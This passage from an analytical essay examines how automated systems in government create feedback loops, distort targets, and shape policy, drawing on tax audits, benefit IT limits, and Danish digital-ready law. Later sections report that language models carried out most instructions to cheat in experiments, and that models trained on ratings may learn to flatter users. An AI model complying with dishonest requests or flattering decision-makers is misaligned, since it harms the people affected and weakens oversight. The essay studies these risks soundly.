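If ε is 0.5 and the first prediction is 10, the next ones are 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and they approach 20. If ε is 1.2, the next ones are 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and they keep growing as long as the centre can add more appointments.

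At 20, the model is perfectly accurate, so retraining changes nothing and comparing predictions with outcomes reveals no fault. But clients are missing twice as many appointments as they would if the centre ignored the prediction, and they may be losing benefits as a result.

A stable model can also be bad at prediction. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the only stable model has the largest prediction error of all the available models, once people have reacted to it. Some of these cases satisfy ε < γ / β, so retraining reliably leads designers to the worst model. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and best models lie close together when people react weakly and the penalty meets some further conditions. But "best" in this theory means only the smallest prediction error, so even the best model may leave people worse off.

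Sometimes repeated retraining never produces a stable model. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. Police could cause something similar by patrolling only the districts where a model predicts crime. If the patrols deter all crime there, the retrained model predicts none, the patrols leave and the crime comes back.

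Later work has looked for ways to make retraining safer. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that training on the last two rounds of data, instead of only the latest, guarantees a stable result in a somewhat wider range of cases. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) develops margins of error for models that designers keep retraining, drawing on methods that combine a few carefully checked outcomes with many unchecked cases. These tools are useful, but *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, confirms that the original guarantee disappears if any of its assumptions fails. An agency seldom knows its own ε, but it could estimate it by changing the model in a few randomly chosen offices and measuring how the data change.

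Ordinary validation can miss feedback effects. *Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments* (2020) simulates a parole officer who consults a risk score at every meeting before deciding whether to impose stricter conditions. The score could pass the usual validity tests and still have problems with accuracy and fairness, because those tests don't measure how one decision affects the next score.

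### When the measure becomes the target

Managers can create a similar loop without retraining anything. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people start aiming for it.

If an agency has to decide 90% of claims on time, deciding a late claim tomorrow rather than in six months doesn't change the percentage, so staff can better meet the target by working on claims that can still make the deadline. They can also refuse incomplete applications instead of asking for the missing document. Both practices raise the percentage, but some families wait longer or have to apply again. The agency would detect much of this by tracking how long the oldest claims have been waiting and how many refused applicants soon reapply.

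Money recovered is a more dangerous target because the agency's own mistakes can add to it. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* examines whether officials present each of six American welfare systems in terms of money saved and violations detected or of people reached and harm prevented. Michigan's fraud program would have looked excellent if judged by violations detected, although most of the findings it made without staff involvement were wrong.

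If designers train a model on successful debt recoveries, it will select people who pay without arguing. Some of those people owe the money and others are too frightened or too busy to object, but their payments look the same in the data.

Congress tried to limit this kind of pressure at the US Internal Revenue Service. According to the National Taxpayers Union's *Shaping a Future of Fairness* (2024), a 1988 law prohibited the agency from using enforcement results to evaluate its collection employees. The same principle should apply to software, since training a model to maximise recoveries gives it a target that Congress wouldn't let managers set for a person. For both staff and software, an agency could count only recoveries that still stand after appeals and a random check.

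### Getting facts from outside the loop

An agency can break the feedback loop by choosing some inspections at random. The IRS's National Research Program audits a random sample of about 15,000 tax returns a year. The IRS trains its main risk model on those audits and leaves out the ones that the model itself selected.

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used nine years of these random audits to test several ways of choosing 600 returns a year to audit. The researchers already knew the result of every audit, so they could calculate how much under-reported tax each method would have found and how well it would have estimated the average across all taxpayers.

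| How the method chose returns | Tax found over nine years | Average error in the estimate | Audits that changed little or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted amounts only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 36.5% |
| Mostly highest amounts, about a tenth at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 38.3% |
| By lottery, with better odds for higher amounts | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 37.6% |
| Entirely at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 53.1% |

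Choosing a small share of audits at random sacrificed little or no revenue, since the differences in revenue among the first three methods could be due to chance. The lottery method corrects its estimate in the same way as Ensign and colleagues, by giving more weight to returns that were unlikely to be selected. Its errors average out to almost nothing over many runs, but a single estimate can be far off. The standard deviation was 31%, compared with 9% for the method that targeted the highest amounts. An agency that needs a reliable figure every year would have to give up some revenue or do more audits.

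Random audits also miss whatever auditors can't detect. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the IRS raises its estimate of under-reported individual income tax from $145 billion to $278 billion to account for this. The IRS hasn't analysed why its examiners miss so much.

Another remedy is a held-out group, a randomly chosen set of people, places or days that the agency handles without the model. Comparing this group with the rest shows whether the system improves people's lives, which is a separate question from whether it predicts well. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which data-driven advising raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. In another trial, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers access to a tool that recommended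 programmes for jobseekers, but the caseworkers largely ignored it.

If the system works, a held-out group goes without the system's benefits for a while. The agency also needs people who can still do the job without it. In one Los Angeles division, a trial lasted 172 days, but the researchers could use only 124 of them because the human analyst was sometimes absent.

The agency can also use data that its system did not help produce, such as the health survey in the Oakland study. Such surveys are expensive, and national ones rarely have enough respondents to describe a single neighbourhood. Complaints and crime reports cover more places but also have gaps. Semsar and colleagues cite a simulation of Bogotá in which districts where victims seldom reported crime received too few predicted hot spots, even though the data came from victims and not from patrols.

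### The burden on innocent people

Random inspection means investigating people whom nobody has reason to suspect. *Compensate Taxpayers for “No Change” National Research Program Audits* (2024), a proposal from the National Taxpayer Advocate's independent office within the IRS, calls them "guinea pigs". They have to find documents, perhaps pay an accountant, and live with the stress of an audit so that the agency can improve its formulas.

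Random checks do burden innocent people, but so does inspecting only suspicious cases. In the tax simulation, more than a third of the audits that targeted the highest predicted amounts changed little or nothing. Choosing about a tenth of the audited returns at random added roughly 11 audits with little or no effect to every 600 conducted. Without random checks, an agency may also keep inspecting the same kind of innocent person for years because it has no evidence that others break the rules just as often.

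After complaints at a 1995 congressional hearing, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) came under pressure to stop its random audits, and it didn't resume them for about a decade. Without them, it couldn't update the formulas it used to select returns for audit. The National Taxpayer Advocate thinks this probably reduced revenue and led to more audits of compliant taxpayers, the people that ending random audits was meant to protect.

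The office proposes keeping the audits and compensating people whose returns turn out to be correct. It also suggests waiving any extra tax and penalties unless there was fraud, which might make people more open with auditors. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *2026 Purple Book* (2025) again asks Congress to provide compensation. In 1995, a House committee proposed a credit of up to $3,000. In the simulation, paying that much for every random audit that changed little or nothing would cost about $96,000 a year, or roughly 2% of the tax recovered. The amount would have to be higher today, but compensation still looks affordable.

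Money doesn't make every random inspection acceptable. Checking a tax return at random is much less intrusive than searching someone's home, or stopping people in the street to improve a crime forecast. Police can vary which districts they patrol without searching anyone at random, and a benefits agency can check the records it already holds before it contacts a family. If the only informative check would be too intrusive, the agency should accept that it doesn't know how many violations it misses, and should not let the system's designers record everyone it didn't check as honest.

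## How the system comes to shape policy

The records an agency collects affect what its model learns. Automated systems can also affect what ministers and legislators decide, although it is the job of ministers and legislators to instruct the systems. This is most visible when someone wants a rule that the existing software can't apply in time.

### When the software can't do it in time

In April 2022 the British government raised most benefits by 3.1%, the inflation rate from the previous September. By then prices were rising by 7% a year. Trendall (2022), in *Ageing DWP IT 'stopped Sunak raising benefits to keep pace with inflation'*, summarises a Times report that Rishi Sunak, the chancellor, had discussed a larger rise. Officials reportedly told him this was impossible for six older benefits, because their computer system dated from the 1980s and could process only one increase a year.

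Forecasters expected prices in the new financial year to be about 8% higher than in the year before. Someone whose benefit went from £100 to £103.10 a week would have needed £108 to buy the same things, so they became about 4.5% poorer.

In *IT constraints can shape policy design*, a commentary for the Institute for Government think tank, Tetlow argues that such reports exaggerated the barrier. Universal Credit, which supported about 5.6 million people, ran on a modern system, and officials could change its rates very quickly. Older benefits such as Jobseeker's Allowance needed a few months' notice. Officials found only the state pension difficult to change more than once a year. So Sunak could have ordered a larger rise that reached some people later than others.

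Sunak accepted delays of this kind elsewhere. That spring he raised the income at which employees start paying national insurance, although employers needed until July to update their payroll software. He also announced a council tax rebate when councils had no existing way to pay money back to residents, and three months later many still hadn't sent it. Tetlow concludes that he didn't raise benefits further because he preferred not to, which seems right.

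Software probably mattered more in 2020. At the start of the pandemic, the government raised Universal Credit by £20 a week, or £1,040 over a full year, but didn't do the same for the older benefits. Tetlow thinks the difference between the computer systems helps explain why. Whether an unemployed person got the increase depended partly on which system held their claim, which had little to do with how much they needed the money.

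### The 600-dollar supplement

The US Congress faced a tighter limit in March 2020, when it wanted to help millions of people losing their jobs. States run unemployment insurance, and most replace roughly half of a worker's earlier wages, up to a cap. In remarks published by the Senate Finance Committee (2020), the Democrats' lead negotiator recalled proposing that the federal government replace each worker's lost wages. Labor Secretary Eugene Scalia answered that the states couldn't administer it.

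According to Reuters' *Aging tech means raises for some Americans who lose jobs* (2020), more than half of the states still relied on mainframes programmed in COBOL, a language from 1959. In 2009, many states had needed a separate payment system to add 25 dollars a week. Congress therefore gave everyone the same 600 dollars a week, enough to replace the average wage when added to the average state benefit.

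A worker who used to earn 500 dollars a week and had been getting 250 from the state now got 850, or 170% of their old wage. The table gives the same calculation for other workers in a hypothetical state that pays half of previous wages, up to 450 dollars.

| Old weekly wage | State benefit | Total with the flat $600 | Share of old wage | Supplement needed to match the old wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
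| $300 | $150 | $750 | 250% | $150 |
| $500 | $250 | $850 | 170% | $250 |
| $900 | $450 | $1,050 | 117% | $450 |
| $1,500 | $450 | $1,050 | 70% | $1,050 |

Ganong, Noel and Vavra (2020), in *US Unemployment Insurance Replacement Rates During the Pandemic*, estimated the actual replacement rates from survey data and each state's benefit rules. Between April and July 2020, 76% of eligible unemployed workers qualified for more than they had earned, and the median worker qualified for 145% of their old wage. Congress had aimed at average earnings, which a few high earners pull up. The unemployed had earned an average of $886 a week, but the median was only $630. Counting payroll taxes and lost benefits such as health insurance lowers the median replacement rate to 134%.

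The arithmetic for individual amounts is simple. To bring people up to their old wage with payments capped at 600 dollars, a program would pay either 600 dollars or the old wage minus the state benefit, whichever is lower. RAND's *Is the U.S. Stuck with a Fixed Add-On for Unemployment?* (2020) points out that states already calculated each applicant's average weekly wage. The hard part was getting even a simple change into dozens of old systems while they were handling record numbers of claims. The Department of Labor also thought states would struggle to get enough information, and told Congress that states would find individual payments "exceedingly difficult, if not impossible", according to NPR's *State unemployment agencies could take months to adapt to WH proposal* (2020).

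RAND adds a political reason for the flat payment. Maximum state benefits ranged from $235 a week in Mississippi to $823 in Massachusetts, and some states kept benefits low to keep employer taxes low. A federal top-up to a fixed share of wages would have sent the most money to those states. The flat payment let Congress avoid a dispute over this, so old computers were only part of the explanation. Ganong and colleagues also say that legislators chose a flat sum only partly because they thought individual amounts were infeasible.

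The two parties' use of the argument changed within months. In March, 47 Republican senators voted to cap benefits at workers' previous earnings, and states said this would take six to eight months to set up, according to the Senate Republican Policy Committee's *Helping Unemployed Americans* (2020). In July the administration proposed replacing about 70% of wages, although its labor secretary had earlier ruled out wage replacement. The plan's critics then cited the old computers, and the states' association estimated that most states would need 8 to 20 weeks to set it up. Officials from both Republican and Democratic states objected, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Unemployment Officials Unite Against Wage-Replacement Plan* (2020).

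Even on the shorter estimate, states that started in late March would have finished between late May and mid-August, and the supplement expired at the end of July. A flat payment was therefore a reasonable way to begin. But Congress could have told the states to start work on individual amounts at the same time, which would have given it a real choice in the summer. Although it gave them a billion dollars, partly for better technology, it faced much the same limit four months later.

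The limit made benefits more generous in the United States but less generous for people on the older British benefits in 2020. Old software makes governments more likely to choose whichever option is easiest to program, so it doesn't consistently help one political side. It also gives them an excuse that outsiders can rarely check. A minister who hears that a change is impossible should ask what it would cost, whom it would reach and how soon. In Britain, the "once a year" limit turned out to mean a delay of a few months for some people and almost none for others.

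### Laws written to suit computers

A parliament can avoid some of these conflicts by passing laws that are easy to program. Denmark made this official policy after trouble collecting public debts, and all the parties in parliament agreed that new laws from July 2018 should be digital-ready. The European Commission's *Digital ready legislation* (2020), a set of slides on the Danish experience, describes debts with different time limits, fees and rights of appeal, and incomplete data about individual debts.

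The Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Guidance on digital-ready legislation* (2018) sets out seven principles, including simple rules, definitions shared by authorities and the possibility of automated case processing. Ministries must state in the notes to each bill whether they have followed the principles and, if not, why. The guidance's questions for drafters include whether they have explored wording that would "minimise discretion".

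Clear rules let people work out beforehand whether they qualify, and make it less likely that two offices will treat the same family differently. If several laws define income in the same way, people don't have to report it several times. The guidance keeps discretion where a fixed rule would be plainly wrong, such as in deciding how often a child should see each parent after a divorce. For some benefits, it suggests fixed criteria for common cases and individual judgment for a "residual group". Specialists then have more time for difficult cases, as with Dutch child benefit.

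The guidance contrasts a vague phrase, "majority of the year", with a precise one, "more than 250 calendar days per year". A computer can check the precise phrase directly, but the two set different thresholds. The majority of a 365-day year is at least 183 days, so a person who spends 200 days in Denmark would meet the first condition and fail the second. A minimum of 183 days would have been just as easy to program. The guidance doesn't present the phrases as equivalent, but a drafter looking for a convenient number could easily change who qualifies while seeming only to clarify the wording.

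Sometimes the law changes to fit what a machine can detect. Danish cities have environmental zones that older diesel lorries, buses and vans may not enter without a particle filter. Police couldn't inspect enough vehicles by hand, so parliament allowed cameras that read number plates and check them against the vehicle register. Because the register identifies a vehicle's owner but not who was driving, the same law made the owner responsible for a violation unless the driver accepts responsibility, according to the Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Evaluation of the effort to make legislation digital-ready* (2021).

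That was probably a good trade. Enforcement became much more thorough, and a company that owns a van usually knows who drove it. Still, parliament changed who is liable partly because a camera can't identify the driver, and that reasoning would be harder to accept for an offence that leads to prison.

Gøtze (2024), in *Danish Digital Design and the Gradual Erosion of Technology Neutral Administrative Law*, worries that simplified law may not fit the variety of people and businesses it covers. Gøtze accepts that the reform makes administration more efficient and promotes equal treatment, but wants a better balance between open-ended rules and fixed criteria. Motzfeldt (2024), in *An emerging new sub discipline within Danish Administrative Law*, sees a related threat to the inquisitorial principle, under which an authority must itself establish the facts needed for a correct decision. An authority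 may fail to do this when its computer relies on a register that is wrong.

Most of the senior officials interviewed for the 2021 evaluation thought the policy had made a difference "to some extent". The percentages in the evaluation's chart are all multiples of one seventh, so as few as seven officials may have answered. The officials also said that politicians had often settled the essential choices before drafting began. This suggests that computers have reshaped fewer Danish laws than the policy's wording implies. The agency responded by bringing digital questions into political negotiations earlier.

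Earlier advice would help a parliament avoid the position Congress was in. It could also lead negotiators to drop an option that relies on judgment before anyone else hears of it. A ministry has to explain why it departed from the principles, but it faces less pressure to explain whom the old discretion had helped. The ministry could find out by checking how many of a few hundred past decisions would change under the new criteria.

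### Rules, examples and goals

Anyone who writes an explicit rule for a program has to state what the program should do. Newer systems also let people choose training data or set a goal, and leave the method to the machine. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether this changes what people ask for.

Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported, so reporting a six each time paid the most. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a simple program in one of three ways.

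| Form of instruction | What participants did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reported each roll themselves | About 95% |
| Explicit rules | Chose a number to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| Training data | Picked one of three example datasets, from honest to fully dishonest | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

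The first study had 597 participants. A second, with 801, let people decide whether to delegate, and the half who did behaved almost identically to those in the first. Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the moral discomfort of cheating. A person who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" can't avoid knowing they have asked for a lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to spell it out.

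The percentages probably exaggerate the effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have been honest 14% of the time, which is close to the observed rate. With three datasets, random choice would have made a third of people honest. In the explicit-rules group, hardly anyone could have been honest by accident, yet three quarters were. The researchers found the same pattern when they compared the numbers reported instead of counting honest participants. This supports the finding, although careless dial-turning would have raised those numbers too.

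The participants were also playing for a few cents, so the results may not apply to a government programme. Ministers don't keep the money a system recovers, and journalists may read their instructions. In a later study, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for human helpers and for language models. About a quarter asked for some cheating, much like the explicit-rules group, with no clear difference between instructions for humans and for models. So the vagueness of the instruction seems to matter more than whether a machine receives it, and a minister can give human officials a vague instruction too, such as "bring down fraud".

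But the experiments resemble what happens when an agency trains a model to maximise recovered money. The agency never has to write "collect from people who are too frightened to object". Robodebt showed that explicit rules can still include a bad instruction, but a critic can find that instruction in the code. An agency that sets a goal could get some of the same benefit by writing down what the system must not do to reach it. Whoever approves the goal should also first review a sample of the decisions it produces.

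### The people who prepared the emperor's papers

A policy maker also needs to know what is happening and what the options are, and software increasingly prepares that information. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compares this with imperial China, where the emperor had the formal right to decide but couldn't read every report.

Under the Qin dynasty, a chancellor brought a deer to court and called it a horse. He later prosecuted the officials who had called it a deer, and then everyone was afraid to contradict him. Tang emperors used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military orders because the regular bureaucracy was slow, and the eunuchs came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. Under the Ming, secretaries drafted replies for the emperor, who could approve a draft with much less effort than it took to write a different one.

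Niu sees a modern version of each. Language models trained on human ratings may learn to agree with the user. Retrieval software chooses which documents a person sees, and drafting assistants write the text that someone signs. The "trap" is that the person in charge keeps the right to decide while the practical ability to decide moves to whatever prepares the papers.

Suppose a minister is reviewing the income limit for a grant and has received 4,000 public comments. An automated assistant selects 20 of them and drafts three options: keep the limit, raise it by 5% or raise it by 10%. If 3,000 of the comments complained about how the agency checks bank accounts, and the retrieval step dropped them as off-topic, the minister would still be free to choose among the three options, but none would address what most commenters complained about.

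A human private secretary could have made the same selection, but the software is in some ways easier to check. It can keep a list of everything it left out, with a reason for each item, which is one of Niu's main proposals. An entry showing 3,000 exclusions for one reason would probably prompt someone to ask why. Staff could also run the same request through a second model and compare the results, which they couldn't do with a private secretary. None of this helps if nobody has time to read the list, so Niu would also require a pause before anyone can approve a high-stakes draft.

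### Fewer failures or fewer reports

Niu also looks for signs of the trap in data from ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024, testing whether a country has fewer publicly recorded AI failures after its government puts more services online. The data on failures come from the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on media reports. The measure of online services is a United Nations score from 0 to 1.

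The analysis compares each country with itself over time. When the online services score was 0.1 higher, the chance that the database recorded any failure in that country the following year was about 10 percentage points lower. With only 80 observations, this estimate is very uncertain, with a rough 95% interval from a 21-point fall to a 1-point rise. A second method gave a clearer result but had to leave out four countries where the outcome never changed, leaving six countries and 48 observations. Among failures that became public, Niu found no clear link between online services and the number per inhabitant.

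Niu suggests that capable administrations absorb failures internally, so fewer reach the public. The alternative is that they fail less often. The database can't settle this, because

recorded failures = actual failures × share that becomes public.

If a country used to have 20 failures a year and 10% of them became public, the database would have recorded two. A fall to one could mean 10 failures with 10% made public, 20 with 5% or 40 with 2.5%. The country could have become safer, stayed the same or become more dangerous. Niu acknowledges that the data can't show which happened.

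Niu supports the darker reading with Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where harm built up for a long time in countries with highly digital governments. These cases show that a quiet system can be a bad one, but not how often that happens, because quiet systems that work don't lead to inquiries. Robodebt also fits the theory awkwardly, since officials, not software, kept the key detail from Cabinet.

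The measure is also weak because the database covers failures by companies as well as governments, and it isn't obvious why better government websites would hide a fault in a private company's chatbot. Journalists' interests, languages and budgets also affect which failures the database includes.

A better test would measure errors and publicity separately. Auditors could check a random sample of decisions from similar benefit systems in several countries, then find out how many of the faults had already appeared in the press, and how long after they began. Niu would be right if highly digital governments made just as many errors but fewer became public, while the optimists would be right if the audits found fewer errors. The public first heard about Australia's unlawful benefit cancellations months after they had stopped, an example of the kind of delay the audits could measure. For now,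 the panel is weak evidence for either concealment or safety.

### A government that needs fewer people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) take the argument much further in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They ask what would happen, including to the state, if AI gradually replaced people in most kinds of work without any sudden takeover.

Governments serve their citizens partly because voters can remove them. Kulveit and colleagues think governments' need for people's help, though less visible, may matter more. Workers pay taxes, soldiers fight and officials apply the law, and all of them can refuse. A government can't easily order troops to attack the towns they come from. If machines did this work, elections could continue, but a government that ignored its citizens would have less to lose.

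The paper compares this with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their people. These states can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and their citizens tend to have less say. A state that mainly taxed the profits of AI companies might develop similarly. Governments would still have strong reasons to automate, including lower costs, an advantage over rival states, and systems that never take bribes or object on grounds of conscience. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but have little influence, while in the worse one they also lose basic freedoms.

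Kulveit and colleagues argue that voters might not stop this, because the pressures reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing workers could spend part of the profit on influencing politics and public opinion, which would weaken the institutions that might restrain them. This is plausible, but their argument does not show how strong the effect would be. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) estimates that common safeguards would delay an irreversible loss of human capacity from 15–20 years to 25–35. These figures come from a simulation, not from any observed government, so they are very weak evidence of when or whether this would happen.

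Critics can also question the comparison with oil. Norway has enormous oil revenues and remains a healthy democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. If that is the reason, countries that build good institutions before they automate may be safer than the argument suggests, but Norway's example is less reassuring for countries whose institutions are weak now.

The strongest doubt is about how often officials refuse in practice. Polish clerks hardly ever overrode the profiling software, and Robodebt continued for years even though staff could see its effects. Refusal isn't always good either, since officials can use it to obstruct an elected government's lawful reforms or favour people they like.

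Experiments suggest that people refuse more often than machines, at least when the request is plainly dishonest. When Köbis and colleagues passed on written instructions to cheat as much as possible, human helpers carried out roughly 25% to 40% of them, even though refusing cost them money. Language models carried out about 60% in a task about declaring income for tax and 95% in a die-roll task. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now very old, so current ones may behave differently. Adding an explicit ban to the end of each request made the models refuse much more often. But whoever controls the system can usually delete the ban, which is easier than overcoming a clerk's moral objections.

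### What human bureaucracies already did

All of this predates computers, because human administrations have always limited, filtered and reinterpreted what their rulers wanted. Front-line officials of the kind Lipsky described did it every day.

| Influence on policy | How people already do it | What software changes |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on what rulers can order | A new rule has to wait until an office has hired and trained staff | Extra staff can't easily speed up changes to an old program |
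| Laws written for whoever applies them | The Dutch Student Finance Act of 1986 spelled out the assessment for form processors | Nobody can make an exception until someone has coded it |
| Vague instructions | Managers set targets without asking how staff will meet them | Nobody has to agree to the method |
| Selected information and options | Officials removed averaging from the Robodebt proposal | One ranking method can select for many offices, but it can also record what it leaves out |

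Software does better in some rows. It doesn't protect its own department's budget, and a minister who distrusts a summary can order another one within minutes. Some of the limits are also getting weaker, because rewriting an old benefits program takes much less labour when AI writes most of the code. Agencies would still have to test the new program against the law, and testing took too long or went wrong in several of the cases described earlier.

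The biggest change is in the scale and uniformity of any one influence. Suppose a minister asks three human advisers about a proposal, and each has a 30% chance of overlooking a serious objection. If they work independently, the chance that all three overlook it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If all three rely on the same model, and the model has a 30% chance of overlooking the objection, the chance that they all miss it is close to 30%, although the minister still hears three people agree. If every ministry uses that model, the whole government can miss the same objection. Human advisers who went to the same university aren't fully independent either. Using models from different suppliers would help, as long as they don't tend to overlook the same things.

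Automation also removes people who could refuse. Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of 200 officials, and each has a 2% chance of refusing and telling a court or a journalist. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ = 98%.

If five engineers can carry out the same order by changing a program, the chance is

1 − 0.98⁵ = 10%.

Real officials influence one another, so the first figure is too high. A single refusal also may not stop anything, because a manager can often find someone else. The difference is still large, even if no official is especially brave, because a large office has more people who might object and more who know enough to explain what is wrong.

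A government could deliberately keep part of this check by requiring, for example, 20 people in different offices to approve any program change that takes away income. The chance of at least one refusal would then rise to 33%. The approvers would need legal protection and enough time to understand the change, or they would likely approve it without proper review. The requirement would slow down good changes too, so a government should reserve it for changes that could do serious harm, and let a single official pause the program.
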